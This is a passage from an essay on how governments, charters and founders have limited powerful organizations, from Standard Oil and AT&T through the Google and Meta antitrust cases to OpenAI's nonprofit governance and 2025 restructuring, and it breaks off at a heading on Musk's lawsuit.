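Standard Oil's managers kept expanding its pipelines and sales network, and in the late 1880s they started buying oil fields. This fits poorly with Cyert and March's theory, in which a market leader with steady results should be satisfied. But the managers also feared that the Pennsylvania fields would run dry, and in that theory a threatened shortage is the sort of problem that prompts a search for solutions.

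Ohio sued first, in 1890. Two years later its supreme court ruled that Standard Oil of Ohio had to leave the trust, an arrangement under which nine trustees held the shares of all the Standard companies. The trustees announced that they would wind up the trust, but the same few men kept control of the companies. In 1899 they put the shares into a New Jersey company, because New Jersey had changed its law to let one company own others. Ohio could do little about a company in another state.

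Control therefore had to come from the federal government. The Sherman Act of 1890 had made it a crime to monopolize trade between the states, but the government did not use the act against Standard Oil until 1906. By then the journalist Ida Tarbell had published a long history of the company, based largely on court records and official investigations, and a federal bureau had reported on its secret railroad rates. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil and gave the company six months to comply.

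The parent company complied by giving its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, which left 34 separate companies. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, now owned about a quarter of each. Investors could see for the first time how profitable the parts were, and share prices jumped. By common estimates, Rockefeller's fortune rose from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913. The new companies had the same owners and mostly kept to their old territories, so they were slow to compete with one another.

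Standard was already losing market share to rivals before the court broke it up. After the discovery of huge oil fields in Texas in 1901, new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew quickly, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to about 64% by 1911. Historians disagree about how much damage the monopoly did. Many refiners sold out because they had no real choice, but the price of kerosene fell for most of the period. The economist John McGee went through the trial record in the 1950s and found little evidence that Standard had sold below cost to ruin its competitors.

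Standard Oil's influence on politicians is easier to document. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst published letters showing that one of its executives, John Archbold, had sent money to Joseph Foraker, a senator from Ohio.

### AT&T

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century, and the government let it keep its monopoly in exchange for regulating its prices. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The Defense Department, a large customer, took AT&T's side. The case ended in 1956 with a settlement that let AT&T keep Western Electric if it stayed out of unregulated businesses and licensed its patents. A congressional committee later criticized the attorney general for having hinted to AT&T's lawyer how the company might get a lenient settlement.

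The Justice Department sued again in 1974. One of its main charges was that AT&T used its local networks to hold back long-distance rivals such as MCI, which needed those networks to reach customers. The defense secretary asked the department to drop this case too, but William Baxter, who ran its antitrust division, refused. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and its research laboratories.

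The order was easier to enforce than a rule against unfair treatment, because AT&T no longer owned the local networks and could not favor itself on them. Long-distance prices fell, though partly because regulation changed. The federal judge Harold Greene still had to supervise the settlement for 12 years. In 2005 one of the seven regional companies bought AT&T and took its name, and by the end of 2006 that company included four of the original seven.

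### Google's search engine

Google got its lead in search largely by offering a better product. Even Vaheesan (2026), a critic of the company, credits it in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* with a superior tool that made rivals such as AltaVista irrelevant. The government's case, filed in October 2020, was about how Google kept its lead.

Google paid Apple, phone makers and browser developers more than $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine. Few people change the default, so the payments kept users away from rivals. Search engines improve by learning from what their users type and click, and the rivals' results stayed worse for lack of data. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the Sherman Act. He found that the contracts closed off about half of the market to rivals, and that Google could charge advertisers more than it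 could have with real competition. He also criticized the company for deleting employees' chat messages that might have been evidence.

The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser, and to ban the payments. He refused both in September 2025, partly because a ban would hurt the companies that Google pays. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, lets Google keep paying to be the default, but the agreements can last no more than a year and must leave its partners free to promote competitors. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its data at cost, and supply them with search results for five years. In the first year a competitor may get Google's results for up to 40% of its American queries. This limit falls over time to give competitors a reason to build their own search engines.

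The orders also cover generative AI products, so Google cannot use its app store to force its chatbot onto phones the way it spread its search engine.

Google filed its appeal on 16 January 2026 (PPC Land). The Justice Department and a group of states appealed the following month (Engadget, *DOJ and states appeal Google monopoly ruling to push for harsher penalties*). By October the government side had dropped its request for the sale of Chrome and asked only for a ban on Google's payments to be the default (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). A ban would matter because a one-year contract does little for a rival that can't match Google's offer when the year is up. Google argues that "competition on the merits" never breaks the law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

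Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. Meanwhile, they were still fighting over how to carry out the previous year's orders. Google complained that the government's demands went beyond what the judge had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

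### Google's advertising tools

The second Google case concerns software that fills advertising space on websites. When someone opens a news page, a program called a publisher ad server decides which ad to show. It can offer the space on an exchange, where advertisers bid for it just before the page loads. Google owns the leading ad server, which has 91% of the market according to PPC Land, and a leading exchange, AdX.

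Owning both let Google set the rules of auctions it took part in. One of its policies, Last Look, let AdX see the best outside offer before making its own. Suppose the best outside offer is $2.00 and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $3.00. With Last Look, AdX could win at just over $2.00. Without it, AdX would have had to guess, and an offer of $2.60 would have earned the publisher almost 60 cents more. Rivals would also have won some of the auctions they lost.

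The Department of Justice (2025) says it sued Google in January 2023 over conduct going back more than 15 years. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and had tied the two products together. She rejected a third claim about the tools advertisers use.

The government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year. It argued that no list of rules would be enough, because a company that controls the software can favor itself in ways that outsiders can't detect. Google answered that a sale could break a system that handles 55 million requests a second. On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*).

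She ordered changes to Google's conduct instead. Under the ruling, as the Department of Justice (2026) describes it, AdX must submit real-time bids to competing ad servers, and both Google products must work with Prebid, an open-source system for the same kind of auction. Google must also share data and stop favoring its own tools in the bidding. The department called this "substantial relief", though it had argued throughout the trial that such rules would not work. It got more than Google had first offered, because Google's executives kept making new concessions while testifying.

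Two critics think the orders are far too weak. Vaheesan, who works for an anti-monopoly group, complains that judges have twice found Google guilty but let it keep the tools it used to break the law. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, expects the ruling to change very little. The European Commission, which fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025 over the same business, has also taken the view that only selling part of that business would solve the problem, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

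Investors seem to agree that the rulings are mild. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth $4.11 trillion on the day of the advertising decision, and its share price had risen by 45% in the year since the search decision, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Much of that rise came from enthusiasm about AI, so it is a poor measure of what the orders cost. Publishers including the Daily Mail are still suing Google over the same conduct, and in October they opposed its request to pause their trial during its appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

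### Meta

Facebook, now called Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, reviewed the Instagram purchase at the time and did not block it. In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo both purchases. Its evidence included a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that it is better to buy than to compete.

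Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial. It had defined the market as services for keeping up with friends and family. Boasberg found that people now use Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers, as they do on TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta had no monopoly in a market that included those two apps. He did not have to decide whether buying Instagram was legal in 2012.

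The FTC appealed, and in October 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Meta responds that posts by friends make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce supports Meta (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*).

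The FTC would have had a stronger case if it had sued in 2014, when TikTok was not available in the United States. The delay helped Meta, but during those years Meta gained a competitor it couldn't buy. If Boasberg is right, TikTok has limited Meta's power more than any official has, while the FTC's account implies that Meta had a monopoly for years that no court will now examine.

### What made control possible

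| Company | First act or lawsuit | Main outcome so far | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Regulating Act, 1773 | Crown takes over, 1858 | 85 |
| Standard Oil | Ohio's lawsuit, 1890 | Break-up, 1911 | 21 |
| AT&T | Federal lawsuit, 1949 | Break-up, 1984 | 35 |
| Google (search) | Federal lawsuit, 2020 | Limits on contracts, 2025 | 5 |
| Google (advertising) | Federal lawsuit, 2023 | Rules for its tools, 2026 | 3.6 |
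| Meta | Federal lawsuit, 2020 | Government loses, 2025 | 5 |

The recent cases look faster partly because they have only reached the end of a trial. They have also led to much weaker orders. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal enforcers have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

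In India, the East India Company's success depended mainly on the strength of the state it faced. The company lost to the Mughal Empire in 1690, when the empire was near its height. By 1757 the empire had fragmented, and the company defeated the ruler of Bengal, then took the right to collect Bengal's taxes from a Mughal emperor who lacked the army to refuse. Parliament never had to fight the company because the company depended on Britain. Its directors and shareholders lived in London, its European officers were British subjects with families at home, and in 1773 it needed a loan to stay in business.

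The charter gave Parliament another advantage. A government usually has to take the initiative against a company, but the East India Company had to ask Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years. Modern companies don't need such renewals, but they still depend on courts to enforce their contracts and on employees who can testify against them. An AI system might not depend on either. This kind of control is limited because a company can sometimes choose which state to depend on, as Standard Oil did when it moved to New Jersey.

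Rivals supplied much of the pressure on states to act. Merchants shut out of the India trade lobbied for the act of 1813, and MCI won a lawsuit it brought against AT&T while the government's case was going on. Competitors know which of a company's practices do harm, and they gain if the state intervenes. The people who suffered most had less influence. Bengal's farmers had no vote in Britain, and the East India Company came before Parliament in 1772 more because of its debts than because of the famine.

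Investigators also needed records. The parliamentary inquiries of 1772 and 1773 drew on the East India Company's accounts and questioned Clive himself, and Tarbell could write her history of Standard Oil because earlier lawsuits had documented so many of its dealings. Google trained its employees to avoid writing things that might later be used against it. The government still won both of its cases against Google at trial, which suggests that a company can't do business on this scale without leaving a great deal of evidence.

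These cases are famous because governments acted, so we can't use them to estimate how often a company gains power that no government ever challenges. We would need that number to say how reliable any of these conditions is.

### Regulators as allies and as rulers

A regulator can also end up working for the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became attorney general the next year, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal commission that regulated railroads. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to side more and more with the railroads as it grew older.

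The economist George Stigler generalized the point in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often want regulation because the state can keep out competitors more effectively than any company can. One of his examples was the board that licensed American airlines, which had not let a new airline into the main long-distance routes since 1938. But captured regulators don't always last. Congress began to deregulate the airlines in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

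The East India Company gained influence over its overseers through money. Company officials who came home rich bought seats in Parliament, and under the act of 1793 the company paid the salaries of the Board of Control. The board's ministers still had their own aims, and sometimes wanted more conquest than the directors did. Moving a decision from a company to a government may therefore give it to people who want the same thing.

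Every organization that restrained a company in these cases was itself powerful, and some gained by it. The British Crown replaced the East India Company as India's ruler in 1858, took over the company's territories, army and tax collectors, and ruled until 1947. Several million people died in the famine of 1876–78, when grain exports continued and officials under the Crown limited relief to save money.

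The American break-ups divided oil refining and telephone service among private companies rather than putting them under government ownership, and the courts that ordered this had no use for the businesses themselves. That seems a better model of control, since it reduced one organization's power without adding the same amount to another's. It also needed a government strong enough to give the order, and voters, judges and rival parties held that government in check.

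## Organizations that limited their growth or closed themselves

Governments forced the East India Company, Standard Oil and AT&T to give up power. A few organizations have limited their own growth or planned their own end under much less compulsion. To judge how unusual they are, we need to know how often organizations end. American federal agencies are well documented, but the two best-known counts of how often they end seem to contradict each other.

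### How often government agencies die

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) and found that only 27 of the older ones, about 15%, had disappeared. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 of them (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis prints the percentage as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct 59%. Kaufman's agencies disappeared at a rate of about 0.3% a year and Lewis's at about 3.8%, roughly twelve times as fast.

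Much of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman looked only at 1923 and 1973, so he missed any agency created and abolished between those dates. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, list 63 federal organizations that began in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. By their dates, 43 of these were gone before 1973, so Kaufman's method would miss them all. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure.

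Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of abolition also depends on its age, peaking about five years after its creation. Many of Kaufman's agencies were already past that age by 1923, whereas Lewis followed his from the start.

Lewis and Kaufman also defined death differently. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on some of the work elsewhere. Kaufman counted a death only when the boundary around the group had vanished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a new board in the Department of Transportation to do the remaining work.

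Neither count is good evidence of whether organizations are willing to close, because politicians made most of the decisions to close them. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of ending was about two-thirds higher when the president belonged to a different party than the president in office when it was created. Politicians sometimes close an agency because its work is done. The eight Roosevelt organizations that gave relief to the poor and unemployed during the Depression lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. The polio foundation had also largely finished its work, but its own leaders chose to continue.

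### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The airline regulator in Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which for about four decades decided which airlines could fly which American routes and what they could charge. President Gerald Ford proposed abolishing it in February 1975. In April 1976, under chairman John Robson, the Board became the first regulatory body to support deregulation, according to WordDisk's *Civil Aeronautics Board*. President Jimmy Carter then made Alfred Kahn, an economist who favored competition, its chairman. The deregulation law of October 1978 removed the Board's powers in stages and set a date for abolishing it. Carter (1978), in *Civil Aeronautics Board Letter on the Resignation of Alfred E. Kahn*, told the Board's members and staff that he and the Board had strongly supported the law.

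Congress decided to close the Civil Aeronautics Board, and the Board could not have reversed the decision. Its staff would lose their organization, though not always their jobs. Kahn left in 1978 to become Carter's adviser on inflation. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 1980 that the Board had set up six task forces to move staff to the agencies that would take over some of its functions, and to abolish the other functions by 1985. The *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* transferred some of the remaining duties to the Secretary of Transportation, and the Board closed on schedule at the start of 1985.

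The Civil Aeronautics Board did not fight the Airline Deregulation Act, as an agency that wanted above all to survive would have. Part of the explanation is that presidents chose the Board's members, two presidents in a row wanted to end or shrink it, and Carter put Alfred Kahn, who agreed with him, in charge. Officials who expect to lose also have a reason to cooperate, because it gives them some say in where their staff go. Even so, Kahn and his colleagues worked to remove their own powers, which Niskanen's budget-maximizing officials would not have done.

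### Two foundations with a closing date

Charles Feeney made his fortune from Duty Free Shoppers, a chain of shops for travellers, and gave most of it to a group of foundations called the Atlantic Philanthropies. According to the group, he and its leaders decided in 2002 to spend the whole endowment and close by the end of 2020. They kept to the plan, and by the end the group had given away more than $8 billion in over 6,500 grants. The group's *Harvest Time* (2015) describes it as the largest endowed institution that had ever decided to spend its whole endowment and close.

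The board could have changed its mind in any year, but each grant left less money to continue with. Feeney, the founder, was alive throughout, so the trustees never had to guess what he wanted. The staff had the most to lose. The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Atlantic by the Numbers* reports that staff numbers peaked at 124 in 2010, eight years after the decision to close. Anyone hired after the decision could know that the job was temporary. Atlantic's influence outlasted the foundation because its largest series of grants set up the Atlantic Fellows, a program for people working towards fairer and healthier societies.

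The Gates Foundation, which has about 2,100 employees according to The NonProfit Times' *Gates Foundation To Sunset, Close in 20 Years*, plans to close in 2045. Bill Gates wrote in May 2025 that its first charter, from 2000, called for it to close several decades after he and Melinda French Gates died, and that he had chosen the earlier date with input from the board. He expected the foundation to spend more than $200 billion before closing, twice what it had given away in its first 25 years. He told Fortune that spending the money sooner let the foundation be very ambitious.

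With 19 years to go, nobody can say whether this limit will hold. The only change of date so far brought the closing forward. In January 2026 the foundation set a record budget of $9 billion for the year and announced plans to cut up to 500 jobs by 2030. But the spending will have to rise a good deal further. PBS News' *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025) gives the endowment as $77 billion and the value of his promised gift as $107 billion, or $184 billion together. If that money earned 5% a year and the foundation spent $10 billion a year, it would still have about

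184 × 1.05²⁰ − 10 × (1.05²⁰ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $158 billion

in 2045. To run out on time, it would have to spend nearly $15 billion a year, or $295 billion in all. Gates did say that the total would depend on markets and inflation. A foundation with $158 billion left in 2045 would find it far easier to postpone its closing than one with nothing, and its future trustees may never have worked with him.

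The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Limited Life Philanthropy* reports that a growing share of foundations have chosen a limited life since the 1990s. Selection works against these foundations, as it does against groups that do not grow. Suppose one founder sets up a foundation that lasts 20 years and another sets up one that lasts forever, every year for a century. At the end there are 100 permanent foundations and 20 temporary ones. Half of the founders chose a limited life, but only a sixth of the surviving foundations have a closing date.

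### The Cistercian ban on new abbeys

The Cistercians are a Catholic order of monks that began in 1098 with a single abbey at Cîteaux, in Burgundy. By 1152, according to Catholic Answers, they had 350 abbeys, which implies growth of about 11% a year. That year the order's highest authority, a yearly assembly of all its abbots called the general chapter, banned the founding of new abbeys.

The Cistercian abbots had limited their own order's growth, although they stood to gain from new foundations. When an abbey sent out monks to start a house, its abbot gained the right to inspect and correct the new house. Local rulers wanted abbeys on their land and offered endowments for them. Cistercian Abbey's *Medieval Expansion and Developments* reports that most new foundations began with an eager invitation from a ruler or bishop, or with an existing community that wished to join. An abbot could therefore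 believe that the order was too large and still have a good reason to accept an offer. The only obstacle was a rule made by an assembly of his fellow abbots, which met every year and could allow exceptions.

The Cistercian order kept growing after it banned new foundations, but much more slowly. It had over 300 houses when Bernard of Clairvaux, its most famous abbot, died in 1153, and nearly twice as many a century later. That is growth of at most 0.7% a year, compared with 11% before the ban. *The Cistercians from 1153 to 1216* (2010) counts only about half a dozen new houses in England between the ban and the end of the twelfth century. In 1204 even Cîteaux, the order's head house, sent monks to a new abbey, which King John of England had founded at Beaulieu. The ban may have contributed to the slowdown, but the order had also lost Bernard, whose reputation had drawn recruits and patrons,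 and an order with 350 abbeys could hardly have kept growing by 11% a year.

### Owners who want to stay small

Most organizations that stay small do so without a ban on growth. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) uses a survey of 1,214 Americans who were starting a business. Interviewers asked whether they wanted the business to be as large as possible or a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees. Only 24% wanted it to be as large as possible. The median owner expected to have four employees after five years, and the owner at the 90th percentile expected 29.

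Owners' reasons for starting help to explain why many small businesses stay small. Each owner could give up to two reasons, and about half mentioned something other than money, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours. About 41% mentioned a good business idea or a new product, and 34% mentioned income. A plumber who wants to control his own time has a reason not to hire 50 plumbers, because managing them would take up that time. Hurst and Pugsley also point out that small businesses cluster in trades where firms tend to be small anyway, such as law, building and dentistry.

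The growth of new firms fits these modest plans. Hurst and Pugsley looked at 2,617 firms that started in 2004 and were still in business four years later. About 42% of them had added staff since 2005, but fewer than 4% had added more than ten people. Low expectations are one possible cause, but some firms may have wanted to grow and failed to find customers.

A poll for an American small-business lobby seems to contradict them. Dennis (2011), in *Growth*, found that 72% of small employers wanted more staff within five years, 18% wanted no change and 6% wanted to shrink. But the two surveys asked different people different questions. Dennis interviewed established employers shortly after a deep recession, and 24% of his sample only wanted to replace workers they had lost. An owner with three employees who would like five would count as wanting to grow in Dennis's survey and as wanting to stay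 small in the other. Among those who wanted to grow, the largest group hoped to add one to four people. Most owners, then, seem to want to grow somewhat and then stop, which is closer to Cyert and March's satisficing than to a wish for as much as possible.

### What makes a limit last

Eleven of the 63 organizations from Roosevelt's first term had a sunset clause, a provision that limits in advance how long an organization will last. Boin and colleagues found no statistically significant link between having one and ending sooner. They suggest that a deadline may push staff to prove they are indispensable, and that opponents may not bother to attack an agency that seems certain to end.

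The Civil Aeronautics Board and Atlantic Philanthropies closed on schedule, but both had already lost the means to continue. The Board lost its power over routes and fares several years before it closed, so by 1985 there was little left to defend. Atlantic committed the last of its grant money in 2016 and spent its final four years winding down. The Cistercians, by contrast, kept the land, recruits and patrons they needed to found abbeys. These cases suggest that the Gates Foundation's endowment is a better guide to its future than its announcement that it will close.

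Who decides to limit or close an organization also matters. Congress, Feeney and Gates did not depend on the organizations for a living, and they had authority over the people who did. The Cistercian abbots limited their own expansion, and theirs was the only one of the four limits that gave way. Four cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one, because people who can grant exceptions that benefit themselves will probably grant some.

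These cases refute the claim that every organization tries to survive, but instrumental convergence does not imply that claim. Feeney wanted to give his money away, and a foundation with that goal needs to last only until the money is gone. Kahn wanted airlines to compete, which the Board's powers prevented. Closing the organization served each man's goal, so the same reasoning that usually favors survival favored closing. These cases also make it harder to argue that organizations that outlive their purpose had no alternative.

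Hurst and Pugsley's owners are better evidence against a strong tendency than a list of famous exceptions, because they come from a broad sample. Most of them could use more money and influence but preferred a small firm because growing would mean giving up something they valued more. This is evidence against a general pursuit of size, though not of survival, since few people start a business hoping that it will close. It is also weaker evidence about where power ends up than the number of such owners suggests, because most people can work for organizations that kept growing even when most owners are content with a few staff. In 2007, firms with fewer than 20 employees made up about 90% of American employers but had only about 20% of the employees.

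## OpenAI and the attempt to bind an organization by its charter

Feeney and Gates could set closing dates because they had authority over their foundations. A founder who wants a limit to outlast that authority can write it into the organization's charter and rely on courts to enforce it.

Victorian judges enforced such limits strictly. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's charter allowed it to make and sell railway carriages and other railway equipment. LawBhoomi's *Ashbury Railway Carriage & Iron Co. Ltd. v. Riche* describes how the company agreed to finance and build a railway from Antwerp to Tournai, in Belgium, but later backed out, and the other party, Riche, sued. In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the contract had never been valid, because building railways was not among the company's stated purposes. Even a unanimous shareholder vote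 could not have made it valid. Lawyers call such an act ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers".

According to Estates Gazette's *Companies and ultra vires*, the rule was meant to protect investors and creditors by keeping a company's money for its stated purposes. It could also have blocked some power-seeking, since a narrow charter and a strict court would have stopped Mobil from buying the owner of Montgomery Ward. But Riche bore the cost in 1875, and a company could use the rule to escape a bargain it regretted.

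Companies got round the rule by writing longer charters. In Cotman v Brougham (1918), the House of Lords considered one that listed 30 separate purposes. According to Casemine's summary, the judges had to accept it because the registrar had certified the company and the law made his certificate conclusive. Under the Companies Act 2006, a British company's purposes are unlimited unless it restricts them, and a restriction generally has no effect on outsiders who deal with the company.

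American states weakened the rule by competing for incorporations. A company could incorporate in one state and do business in another, and the first state collected the fees. New Jersey loosened its law in the 1880s and 1890s and attracted many large companies, including Standard Oil. Delaware followed in 1899, and companies moved there after New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913. A Delaware charter can now state the company's purpose as any lawful activity. Unlike the East India Company's charter, it normally doesn't need renewing.

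Charities remained under stricter law. A nonprofit has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit.

### A nonprofit that needed billions

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company that would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Donors committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

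Delaware's attorney general could enforce the nonprofit's purpose on behalf of its beneficiaries. Since the beneficiaries were all of humanity, none of them was likely to notice a breach and complain.

In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's legal charter is a separate document, the certificate of incorporation filed in Delaware. In the 2018 statement, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

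The charter also gives reasons for gaining power. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI affects society. This is instrumental convergence, even though OpenAI's stated goal was to benefit everyone. The promise to assist a rival worked against this incentive, because OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if it helped somebody else succeed. The mission therefore did not require OpenAI to win, or even to survive as a competitor.

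But OpenAI would decide which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were, and in 2018 no outsider had a clear right to enforce the promise.

### The capped-profit company

The founders had underestimated the cost of computing. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computers and in hiring and keeping talented people. Competing for staff was part of the problem because rivals such as Google could offer them shares, and a nonprofit has none.

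In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and give its employees a stake. It capped each investor's return, at 100 times the investment in the first round, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later justified the cap as a way to share the benefits and to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" by deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

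The new company gave the 2018 principles some legal force. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

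OpenAI's investors and employees had promised not to obstruct the board, but they had no reason to press it to enforce the mission against their own interests. The job of enforcing the mission fell to a few part-time directors.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do so. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

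According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. This was defensible under the 2018 principles, since OpenAI was only a means to a good outcome for humanity. The employees had much more to lose, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many may also have sincerely thought that the board was damaging the mission, especially since it gave them so little explanation.

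In 2023 nearly the whole staff got its way by threatening to resign, a tactic Michels would have recognized from Lassalle, who used it in 1864. The directors kept all their legal rights, but those rights would have been of little use if the researchers had taken their knowledge to Microsoft. No wording in the charter could have prevented this, because employees are free to leave. The board might have won if it had explained its reasons or lined up a chief executive whom the staff trusted.

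### The attorneys general

By 2024 OpenAI needed more money, and investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. In December it proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would keep shares but lose control. The *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, describes the planned nonprofit as entirely separate and its philanthropic projects as having no explicit connection to AI safety.

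SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI but could cut it heavily if the company did not restructure by the end of 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who have authority over charities, resisted the restructuring. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings had begun a review in October 2024, and California's Rob Bonta also investigated. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control after both officials pressed it to.

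OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion, and that the deal lifted long-standing limits on raising capital. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. SoftBank finalized a $41 billion investment two months later, according to Ebrahim (2026).

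The conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed:

- The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
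- The committee's chair, and within a year at least one other director, must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must keep publishing the OpenAI Charter and report every year on its progress toward the mission.

A court in San Francisco hears disputes under the agreement, which neither side can end alone. The agreement gave outside officials a signed contract to enforce, which they had lacked at every earlier stage.

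The agreement also has a large gap, because the nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares that its board can choose to give up. The board must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. He could use that time to go to court, but the agreement does not give him a veto.

### What the nonprofit gained and lost

In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argued that the new structure gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." Under the old structure, much of the nonprofit's reward would have come only after investors had received theirs. The coalition Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a major loss for the public. It welcomed the nonprofit's large stake but pointed out that the old profit cap would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally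 powerful.

Whether the nonprofit is better off depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose that the investors' ceilings added up to $1 trillion and that investors would have received everything until they reached them:

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
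| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The old and new arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount at about $1.35 trillion. The new one pays it more if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but much less in the extreme case for which OpenAI's founders designed the cap. Without a cap, investors also have a reason to want the company to keep growing, however large it gets.

Critics have also made much of changes to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings, which OpenAI changed six times in nine years and which no longer includes the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The 2024 filing cut several sentences down to one, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). This is weaker evidence of a changed mission than it looks, because that sentence is almost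 the same as the mission in the 2018 principles, and California's agreement refers to the mission in the certificate of incorporation, which a tax form can't change.

### Musk's lawsuit

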